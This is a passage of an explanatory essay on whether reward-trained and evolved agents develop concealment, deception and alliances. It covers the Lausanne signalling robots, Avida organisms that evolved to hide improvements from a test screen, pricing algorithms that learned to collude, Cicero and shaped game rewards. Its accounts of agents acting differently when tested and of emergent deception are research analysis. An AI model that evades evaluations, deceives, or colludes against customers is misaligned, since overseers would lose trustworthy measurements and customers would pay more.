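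The robots in this second study mostly withheld a true message rather than sending a false one, so most of what they did was not lying. Popular Science (2009) nevertheless reported that they "learned to lie to each other", and Live Science ran the headline *Robots Learn to Lie*. The robots lit up less often, especially near the food, but the remaining light was still slightly useful. The information index alone does not establish that the light was useful, because it would also be high if light reliably pointed away from the food. But robots remained attracted to blue light for more than 460 generations after the attraction peaked, which suggests that following it still helped them.

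The first robots had random genes and lit up at random, but Popular Science also said that the experimenters had programmed them to light up at the food, which makes the later darkness look like a betrayal. A third of the robots avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Mitri and colleagues attribute this variety to weak selection, but the article presented the robots that avoided the light as having evolved to detect liars. Yong (2009) used a similar headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but correctly described the concealment and explained why it remained incomplete.

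It helps to separate three things that people call deception:

- **Concealment** means withholding information that others could have used.
- **A misleading signal** leads others to act against their own interests and benefits the sender, however the sender came to produce it.
- **Intended deception** means misleading others because one expects them to form a false belief.

The 2009 robots concealed information. The 2007 robots that were unrelated to one another are a better candidate for misleading signals. They lit up away from the food, others approached the light, and their groups scored lower than groups without lights. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* calls the strategy deceptive. Abrams wrote another "learn to lie" story about these robots, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*.

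The later study makes that description less certain, because under almost the same conditions the remaining light still seemed to point towards the food. The lower scores in 2007 show that the lights harmed the groups, but crowding at the food might explain some of the harm. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) also found in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* that we can't judge a signal's reliability from how often robots produce it. A direct test would be to blind some of the evolved robots to blue light and see whether they found the food faster.

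Researchers still cite the 2007 result without these qualifications. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a paper on strategic communication between AI agents, describes teams of robots that "spontaneously developed deceptive strategies". Deception appeared in only one of the four combinations, and the other three produced useful communication.

### Organisms that passed the screen

Avida is a simulated world of self-copying programs, like Tierra, but its organisms can earn extra speed by performing calculations on numbers the system gives them. A faster organism makes more copies. Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to study how organisms withstand frequent harmful mutations. To do so, he used a screen to try to stop them from getting faster.

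1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. An earlier account in Discover (2005) says that they stopped processing the numbers. Either response would have made a fast organism look slow in the test.

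Such organisms spread because of the screen's rule. The copying rates in the table are invented, and the parent's rate is 1 in both places.

| Type of mutant | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower everywhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes, then loses to faster organisms |
| Faster everywhere | 1.2 | 1.2 | The system deletes it |
| Stops on the test numbers, otherwise unchanged | 0 | 1 | Passes and holds its own |
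| Stops on the test numbers, otherwise faster | 0 | 1.2 | Passes and spreads |

The third type matters because a single mutation is unlikely to produce both the stop and an improvement. Once an organism stops on the test numbers, its measured rate is zero. Offspring that inherit the stop also score zero, so they measure no faster than their parent and pass the screen, even if they have improved. Lehman and colleagues do not trace the order of the mutations, but this route would require no luck beyond the first step.

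An organism needed only code whose effect depended on the numbers it received, and Avida's organisms already evolved to use those numbers. No organism had to know about Ofria or work out that a test existed. The system deleted fast mutants whose speed showed in the test and left those whose speed didn't. Ofria told Discover that the organisms said "Let's play dead", which summarizes the result vividly but attributes a thought to them that isn't needed to explain it.

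Ofria then gave the test environment random numbers like those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms began performing the useful calculations only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a new calculation with probability $p$. It survives the test if it skips the calculation there, which happens with probability $1-p$. Afterwards it gets the extra speed a fraction $p$ of the time. The system always deletes mutants with $p=1$, but half of those with $p=0.5$ survive and can outcopy their rivals. These organisms could not tell the test from ordinary life, and behaved in the same random way in both.

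The final remedy was to measure copying in the population itself, so that an organism could no longer pass by copying slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Nobody had written hiding into the objective, although the test favored organisms that hid. Stopping during the test was useful whatever calculation an organism later learned, so it resembles a convergent subgoal more than a skill that helps with only one task. But every organism was still being selected for the same thing, making copies. The case supports goal realization in a narrow form: when a test removes improved performers, looking unimproved helps preserve many kinds of improvement.

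### Evidence of intended deception

Some researchers explicitly reward deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its designers' aims even though nobody explicitly rewarded it for pretending. The Lausanne robots and the Avida organisms fall between the two, because their objectives contained no term for hiding but hiding improved their chances of being copied. These results don't show what, if anything, an agent represents about the observer.

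One kind of evidence would be that an agent hides information only when someone could use it. An experimenter could place a robot at the food with companions whose cameras are off, or enlarge the food so that all ten robots fit. A robot that turns off its light because it expects a crowd should then leave it on. The Lausanne robots were poorly equipped to distinguish these cases. Floreano and Keller note that their controllers had fewer than 15 neurons, and their inputs registered only red light, blue light and the type of floor. They could not directly detect a robot whose light was off or what it had seen.

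An agent that understands why it is hiding should be able to change its method when the old one fails. Lehman and colleagues report that some competing robots kept their lights on at the food but drove behind it, where it blocked the others' view. If one robot had switched between turning its light off and driving behind the food, depending on which would work, it would have shown some grasp of what the others could see. We would expect selection alone to produce separate robots that each inherit one method.

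Ofria's change to the test numbers was, in effect, an experiment of this kind. Stopping no longer reliably protected the organisms, and the population evolved a different behaviour. An individual that understood the screen could have responded to the new numbers without a mutation.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the agent. Researchers would look for internal activity that tracks what an observer knows, change it without changing what the observer knows, and check whether the agent's message changes accordingly. Jenner and colleagues used a similar intervention to show that a chess network's choice of move depended on its representation of a later move.

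These standards matter for newer experiments in which the agents can write. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 bidding scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The paper argues that deception emerges "when agents face asymmetric information and utility-driven selection". The Lausanne robots faced both conditions, and they evolved concealment without any model of their rivals. A false bid that wins a contract is a misleading signal, but researchers would need more evidence to show that the bidder intended to mislead. For example, they could test whether it exaggerates its experience only to clients who cannot check, and whether it still makes this distinction when the method of checking is new to it.

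## When alliances form and when they do not

Most of the agents described so far gained by taking from others, blocking them or keeping them uninformed. An ally can be just as useful, because two agents that help each other can move heavier loads, defend food from a third or keep prices high. These abilities would serve many different goals, so Bostrom's reasoning about convergent subgoals seems to apply to alliances too, although his list does not include them. In experiments, however, simple rewards produce alliances much less readily than they produce attacks.

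### Robots that helped their relatives

The Lausanne group that evolved robots with blue lights also studied cooperation. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment, published in 2009, in which groups of ten small robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone, earning 1 point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for every robot in the group, including those that had not helped. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. When it held both kinds, groups of unrelated robots pushed the small tokens, while groups of clones mainly pushed the large ones.

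Suppose two robots working together take as long to push one large token as each would take to push two small ones alone. If they push the large token, each gets 1 point instead of 2, so selection on individual scores favours the small tokens when the robots are unrelated. But the group gets 10 points instead of 4, and in a group of clones all 10 go to copies of the same genome.

The biologist William Hamilton gave this idea a general form in 1964. Helping spreads when

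$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to those it helps, and $r$ is their relatedness, meaning roughly how much more likely they are than an average member of the population to share the helper's genes.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set the costs and benefits directly. Their simulated robots worked in groups of eight. A robot that pushed a food item to the wall could keep the reward, worth $c$, or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward of $b$ equally. One output of its neural network determined which it did. The experimenters controlled relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones.

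If a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one 4, $b$ is four times $c$. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, two robots picked at random have a 75% chance of being clones of each other, so $r$ is about 0.75. A robot that shares gives up 1 point and its genes gain $0.75 \times 4 = 3$, so sharing should spread. In a group of three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third, $r$ is about 0.25. The genes then gain $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ point, which equals the point given up, so selection should favour neither choice. Among unrelated robots, a robot's genes gain nothing from sharing.

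Waibel and his co-authors combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots over 500 generations. The first robots behaved at random and shared about half their items.

| Relatedness compared with $c/b$ | What Hamilton's rule predicts | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Sharing spreads | Robots shared most items |
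| Equal | Selection favours neither choice | Sharing stayed near one half on average, but populations drifted far apart |
| Lower | Sharing disappears | Robots kept most items |

The rule predicted the direction correctly in every combination. Sharing never quite became universal or disappeared, because mutation kept reintroducing the alternative. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, attributes this quantitative confirmation to the experiment with large and small tokens, but it comes from the later experiment. The later experiment also made sharing easy to evolve, since a robot only had to change one output and the reward reached the others automatically.

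The robots could not recognize their relatives or remember how others had treated them. A robot that shared an item got nothing in return, and the behaviour spread only because its companions carried the same genes. Unlike the Khepera's recharging, sharing was therefore not a way for the robot to raise its own score. An alliance can be an instrumental subgoal only if the agent gains from it, usually because its partner helps in return.

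### Why reciprocity did not evolve

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave unrelated simulated robots a good opportunity to exchange help. The robots collected food in pairs for 20,000 time steps. A moving robot got stuck about once every 2,000 steps and then needed 2,000 steps on average to free itself. If its partner came and stayed close, it got free in about 400 steps, but the partner lost time for collecting food. Each robot kept the same partner throughout, and one input to its network showed how often that partner had helped it before.

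In ten runs of 2,000 generations, the robots became good at finding food but almost never helped. A partner's record made no difference to how much a robot helped. In a separate test without the memory input, robots paired with their own clones evolved to help.

The robots could reciprocate. When André and Nolfi rewarded reciprocity directly, they bred a robot, the Reciprocator, that helped only when its memory input showed a helpful partner. They then added about one Reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, and reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. So reciprocity was useful once enough robots practised it, but it didn't evolve without this help.

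The intermediate steps make it hard for selfish robots to evolve reciprocity. The closest efficient reciprocator the researchers bred differed from a selfish robot at 15 positions in its network, and the first mutations in that direction did harm. Some mutants were so attracted to their partner that they neglected food, and others collided with it and could not get away. Selection would normally improve a clumsy new skill, but a clumsy reciprocator gains nothing from reciprocating while its partners are all selfish, so selection removes the tendency before it can improve.

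This is another case of goal realization without goal pursuit, like the Khepera robot that never learned to recharge among obstacles. The extra difficulty here is that a reciprocator gains only if its partner already reciprocates, while a Khepera that crossed the charger by luck gained immediately, whatever other robots did.

### The alliance dilemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Nobody can have an ally in a two-player game of this kind, such as chess, but when there are three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, whose teams the designers had fixed, these players had to find their own partners.

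The definition of an alliance dilemma builds on the social dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $R$ if they cooperate and $P$ if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets $S$ and the other gets $T$. The game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$, and players have a reason to defect, which may be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$), or both. A game with three or more players contains an alliance dilemma if two of the players face a social dilemma for some fixed behaviour of the others.

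Hughes and his co-authors generated 1,000 random three-player games, each with two possible actions and the same rules for every player. In each game they fixed one player's chance of choosing the first action, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and checked whether the other two then faced a social dilemma. They found at least one of these alliance dilemmas in 54% of the games. Such dilemmas are therefore common in this family of games, though they may be more or less common in others.

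In one of the games, called Matching, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses heads. The table gives the payoffs of the first and second players, in that order.

| | Second player chooses tails | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
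| First player chooses tails | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| First player chooses heads | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The two could agree on tails and earn 1/2 each. But suppose the second player chooses tails with probability $x$. The first player then earns $x/2$ on average from tails and $x/2 + (1-x)/3$ from heads, so heads is better unless the second player always chooses tails. Each player therefore learns to favour heads, which makes tails even riskier for the other. Hughes and colleagues found that two independent learners always ended up choosing heads and earning 1/3 each, unless they started out allied.

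Greed can be as damaging as fear. In a game called Odd One Out, a player wins everything by being the only one to choose an action. Against a stubborn third player, two learners could average 3/8 each by allying and mixing their choices, but they drifted towards a point where both earned nothing.

### Contracts and how agents learned to sign them

The DeepMind team used a longer game called Gifting to test whether contracts would help. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of those chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share the payoff of 1. If all three players throw away all their chips, they draw and get 1/3 each. Two players who exchange all their chips get 1/2 each, but either could do better by accepting gifts and giving none.

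Three independent learners soon stopped giving chips altogether. When the experimenters replaced one of them with a program that copied the first player's choices, the first player learned to give. The learning algorithm could therefore benefit from a partner that reciprocated, even though it could not produce such a partner itself.

The contract system let each player name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two players proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. Two players with access to contracts consistently reached a two-way draw against a third without access. When all three had access, they competed to be in the winning pair and threw away fewer chips.

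Binding contracts remove the need for trust, so the team also tried a version that agents could break. An agent that had not kept its promise within six time steps lost 1 point. Early in training, agents acted almost at random, so they broke most of their contracts and learned that signing led to penalties. To overcome this, the team sometimes made agents propose randomly chosen matching contracts during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, then discovered contracts to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they still broke some promises.

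The payoff for winning Gifting never changed, so allies had been useful from the start. The learners lacked a way to make a partner's promise reliable, and even after the designers supplied one, the learners needed help to start using it.

### Learning among uncertain friends

A different approach is to change what agents experience in training and test them later in the original game. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, who had also led the hide-and-seek study, described one such method in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). In each training game, agent $i$ receives a weighted mix of everyone's payoffs,

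$$\sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s payoff and the weights $T_{ij}$ add up to 1. The weights change at random from game to game, and each agent gets only a noisy reading of them. In the test, every agent receives its own payoff alone.

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in which both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. In Baker's version, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. If an agent gives weight $w$ to its partner's payoff and $1-w$ to its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 and defecting is worth $4(1-w) - 2w = 4 - 6w$. Cooperating is therefore better when $w$ is above 1/3, and this holds whether the partner cooperates or defects. Since the weights vary, some partners in training benefit from cooperating and others don't. An agent that can't see the weights clearly must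 judge its partner by its partner's actions.

Agents trained only on their own payoffs learned to always defect. Agents trained with random weights on each other's payoffs learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They still did this in the test, when they had no stake in anyone else's payoff. Uncertainty about the weights made this reciprocity more stable. Some agents also learned to use reputation, treating a stranger according to how they had seen it behave towards others, though they did this much less reliably.

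Baker then tested whether agents would form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If the choice is one-sided, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen agent gains 1. Agents trained only on their own rewards formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences found partners and usually kept them for most of the game, even though switching could have earned them more in the short run.

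In a harder game, Oasis, three simulated agents shared a food supply large enough for two. Each earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive and lost many points when it died. Agents could attack each other, and any that died returned after 100 steps. Deaths were split about equally among the three agents when they had no random preferences. Adding random preferences and enough uncertainty shifted up to 90% of the deaths to one agent, which suggests that the other two had allied to keep it away from the food.

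Even so, two agents that Baker put on a fixed team controlled the food more consistently than these alliances did, so the learners had not found the best available strategy. Training was also slow, at about 3.8 million games for every 1,000 rounds of updates. The agents could carry cooperation over into a selfish game, but they learned it partly because the designer had often included other agents' payoffs in the training reward.

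### Learning from varied partners

More recent work varies the partners instead of the rewards. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to maximize only their own payoff in 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from how the game went.

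Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used A2C or a new method that plans with a learned model of the game. When the team removed the simple programs or told the agents who their partner was, the agents went back to defecting.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps. They first trained an agent against varied programs, and it learned to work out its partner's habits during a game and adapt to them. A partner can extort such an agent by rewarding cooperation just enough to make it the agent's best response, while still taking the larger share. They then stopped training the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it in this way. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating more.

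A selfish reward can be enough for cooperation if partners are so varied that agents have to learn to respond to them. This qualifies what Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2020, that independent learners cannot create reciprocity from nothing. But Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which has no third player to ally against and no choice of partner.

Larger groups make cooperation harder to learn. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to use reputation without any rules for assigning it. They play a game in which one agent can give up 0.3 points to give another 0.5. After the same amount of training on one type of network, agents cooperated 73% of the time in groups of 10, 40% in groups of 30 and 34% in groups of 60. These rates were still higher than those of the comparison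 methods. Games were longer in larger groups so that any two agents still met about five times. The larger groups may simply have needed more training, but the result suggests that success with two or three agents is a poor guide to what happens with many.

### Pricing algorithms that stopped undercutting

Competing sellers would also gain from an alliance against their customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs could not communicate and knew only the two prices from the previous round.

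If the sellers met only once, the competitive price would be about 1.47, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The table gives the profits of the first and second sellers, in that order, calculated from these two prices with the study's demand formula.

| | Second seller charges 1.92 | Second seller charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
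| First seller charges 1.92 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| First seller charges 1.47 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge the high price, but each has a reason to undercut the other. But the programs could choose from 15 prices, and they usually settled well above the competitive one. Depending on the learning settings, they earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

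To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and his co-authors forced one program to undercut the other for a single round after training. In a typical case, where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the undercutter lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

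The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment could not work, either because they had no memory and so could not react to a price cut, or because they gave little weight to future profits. With three sellers, the extra profit fell from 85% to 64% of a perfect cartel's, and with four it fell to 56%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine collusion, with punishments that made undercutting unprofitable.

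The distinction matters to economists because many of them count high prices as collusion only if threats sustain them, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains. Without threats, the programs may have failed to find a profitable price cut. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano's team reaffirmed that programs that experiment at random learn genuine collusion. The team's *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) accepts that high prices can also arise where collusion is impossible, and examines how the type and amount of experimentation affect this.

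Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the explanation on 1,024 newly trained pairs, with learning switched off. They reproduced both the high prices and the price war after a forced cut. But in 960 of the pairs, when they forced one program to raise its price, the other also responded by cutting its own. A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price could do this, so this result alone is not decisive. But in 914 pairs, the two programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Their return to high prices after an undercut is therefore not evidence that they respond to cheating in particular.

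Two further tests are stronger evidence against the punishment explanation. The first matched programs with partners from other training runs. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The programs had learned to collude only with the particular partner they trained with.

The second test calculated the most profitable response to each partner's fixed behaviour. The one-round price cut that Calvano's team had tried lost money in 92% of pairs, as before. But a program could have gained 17.5% on average by switching to a better pricing strategy and keeping to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs by a procedure closer to the original, and the possible gain there was smaller, at 10.4%. Calvano's team had reported that in about half of its pairs, the programs already responded to each other in the most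 profitable way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the earlier calculation, which considered only one-step departures.

Later evidence suggests that price wars make a brief, simple undercut unprofitable, but that better ways to cheat remain, which the programs never find because they have stopped experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports the second point with a mathematical analysis, which establishes conditions under which Q-learners' prices stay locked above the competitive level after they stop experimenting.

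Customers pay more either way. It is less clear how far this applies to real markets, because *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. The experiment shows that two selfish learners can settle into an alliance if they meet often enough and remember what happened, but not that either would try to form one with someone new. When Calvano's team paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20% of the cartel level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

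### Cicero and its human teachers

An agent that negotiates with strangers cannot wait that long. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, had to win over new partners within a single game of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them together. A player can rarely advance without help, but players don't have to keep their promises.

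Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know one player was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. It proposed joint attacks, coordinated moves with its allies and reassured neighbours, often well enough to get their support.

Much of this ability came from records of people playing. Meta's researchers trained Cicero's language model on about 13 million messages from some 40,000 online games, so it learned from people how to propose a deal and answer one. A second model learned from recorded games which moves people tend to make. Cicero used it to predict the other players, and also to keep its own plans close to human play. In simplified form, its planning procedure looked for a policy $\pi$ with a high value of

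$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the expected game score, $\tau$ is the model of human moves, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from that model. Increasing $\lambda$ keeps Cicero closer to human play and gives it less freedom to pursue the score. Cicero also trained through self-play to improve its judgement of which positions and moves were good, with the same penalty for departing from human play.

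An earlier Meta agent, DORA (2021), shows why that pull was useful. It learned a version of Diplomacy without negotiation entirely from self-play and reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it learned a style that did not fit with that of agents trained on human games, and its designers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. A strong strategy in the two-player game works against anyone, but success among seven players depends on what the others expect, and self-play can settle on expectations that people don't share.

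The comparison doesn't separate alliance-making from the rest of Cicero's skill, so nobody can say exactly how much of its alliance-making came from people. But Cicero did not have to discover that players can exchange support, or how to ask for it. Its reward and planning mainly helped it choose which deals to pursue and judge when they would benefit it. The general-purpose language models that have since played Diplomacy also started with a great deal of human writing about cooperation and betrayal.

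### What a reward has to be combined with

An agent can take a rival's apples or lock away a ramp without anyone's agreement, so training can reinforce even a clumsy first attempt. The first attempt at an alliance usually fails because the other agent has not yet learned to respond, so something has to make helping worthwhile before reciprocation is common. In these experiments, helping became worthwhile through shared genes or rewards, enforceable contracts, training partners with varied habits, or conventions copied from people. An agent also needs memory and repeated meetings with the same partner to return a favour, but André and Nolfi's robots had both and still did not help each other.

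The fact that allies would be useful therefore does not reliably mean that agents trained on a simple reward, without human data, will seek them. The inference is more reliable for agents trained on human data, because they can start with the conventions that agents trained from scratch failed to discover.

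## How much the designers and the search supplied

Cicero learned from records of human games as well as from a score. Other well-known game systems had other help, such as extra rewards or scripted decisions. When an agent gathers resources because its designers rewarded it for doing so, that behaviour mostly reflects what they already believed about the game.

### The claim that reward is enough

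*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the abilities we associate with intelligence, from perception to language, can all arise because they help an agent maximize a single reward in a rich environment. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a company.

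"Reward Is Enough" argues that many different rewards would demand similar abilities, so the choice of reward may not matter much. This resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals. In the paper's example, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might use vehicles or build a company to collect more, and both would fit Bostrom's list of these subgoals. But many of the abilities the paper discusses, such as perception, don't require taking anything from anyone.

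Silver and colleagues claim that these abilities would help an agent earn reward, which is similar to goal realization. They also conjecture that powerful learning agents will acquire the abilities in practice, which is closer to goal pursuit. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. The Khepera run with obstacles was a small example.

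In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said it rested on assertion instead of specific evidence. He has a point, because the proposal doesn't specify how rich an environment has to be. A supporter could explain any failure by blaming too poor an environment or too weak an algorithm. McGill University's *Reward is Enough* slides are sympathetic to the proposal but describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as not rich enough.

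Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, including learning and imitation. They object to combining several aims into one number by giving each a fixed weight. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
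| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the balanced policy always scores 4. The better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced policy the highest score, even if the robot's owner would prefer it. The designer could avoid this by rewarding the lower of the two totals, which gives the balanced policy 4 and the others 0. The example is therefore evidence against weighted sums, but not against all single-number rewards.

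This fix does not answer Vamplew and colleagues' other objections. Some preferences, such as giving one aim strict priority over another, cannot be expressed as a single number. An agent that has seen only one combined reward also has little basis for adapting when its aims change. They think maximizing a single number is too dangerous a route to general AI, even if it works.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two of the original four, repeat the argument that one reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence, but concede that it does not seem to give people an AI they can reliably steer. They suggest using a neural network to combine measurements such as heart rate or exam results into a reward that suits the user's goal, and to adjust the combination in response to feedback.

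They also write that agents trained on games never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. One of their examples of newer progress is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. Sutton still hopes to do without such human help. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton, at a July conference, called for agents that learn only from actions, observations and rewards, and set their own subproblems. He admitted that nobody can yet build such a design.

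### What the game systems had besides the result

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public. A game involves about 20,000 decisions per hero, compared with around 80 moves in chess, so it is hard to tell from the final result which decisions were good.

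*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding rewards for intermediate events was important for successful training. The researchers chose these rewards using their knowledge of the game, and OpenAI published weights for them.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
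| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The training system deducted points for killing an enemy because the kill already brought a lot of gold and experience. A hero that gained 1,000 gold earned 6 points, more than the reward for winning. But the system also subtracted the other team's rewards, so a team benefited only from the gold it gained beyond what its opponents gained.

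OpenAI Five's objective directly rewarded gathering resources and staying alive. Hand-written rules also set the order in which heroes bought items, and the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Shaped rewards are common in game research, and they can add up to more than the reward for winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) gives agents in a small strategy game 10 points for winning, 1 for each unit of resource they harvest and 4 for each combat unit they produce. An agent can therefore earn more by producing three combat units than by winning. In *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018), the designers rewarded a battle-game agent for having more health than its opponent, so that it would avoid attacks and live longer.

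Designers can also adjust how aggressive an agent becomes. Apart from a bonus at the end, the reward for fighting games in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is proportional to

$$\lambda \times \text{damage dealt} - \text{damage taken}$$

If $\lambda = 1$, an agent that deals 10 points of damage and takes 20 receives a reward of −10. With $\lambda = 3$, the default for Street Fighter II, the same exchange gives it a reward of +10. An observer who didn't know the value of $\lambda$ might mistake the resulting recklessness for something the agent had discovered about the game.

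Designers also reward intermediate progress outside games, and sometimes cap that reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information and earn between 0 and 1 for the accuracy of their answer. Progress in finding the right material adds at most 0.25, so a perfect answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, relied on human examples to reach the top league of human players in 2019. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, but during that training DeepMind penalized it for departing from human play and rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games. DeepMind found the human data critical because random exploration rarely finds a workable strategy in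 such a large game.

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. AlphaStar is a weak precedent for learning without human examples because it relied so heavily on human games.

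### Rewards that evolved

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had no human games to imitate, and an evolutionary process adjusted their intermediate rewards. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes their training in a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams on a randomly generated map try to take each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A comparison agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Another, with hand-tuned intermediate rewards, improved but stayed below the level of strong human players.

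The successful method trained 30 agents at once and worked on two levels:

1. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent had its own formula for turning these points into an internal reward.
2. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximize its internal reward in matches with and against the others.
3. From time to time, the system replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of better ones, including small changes to their reward formulas.

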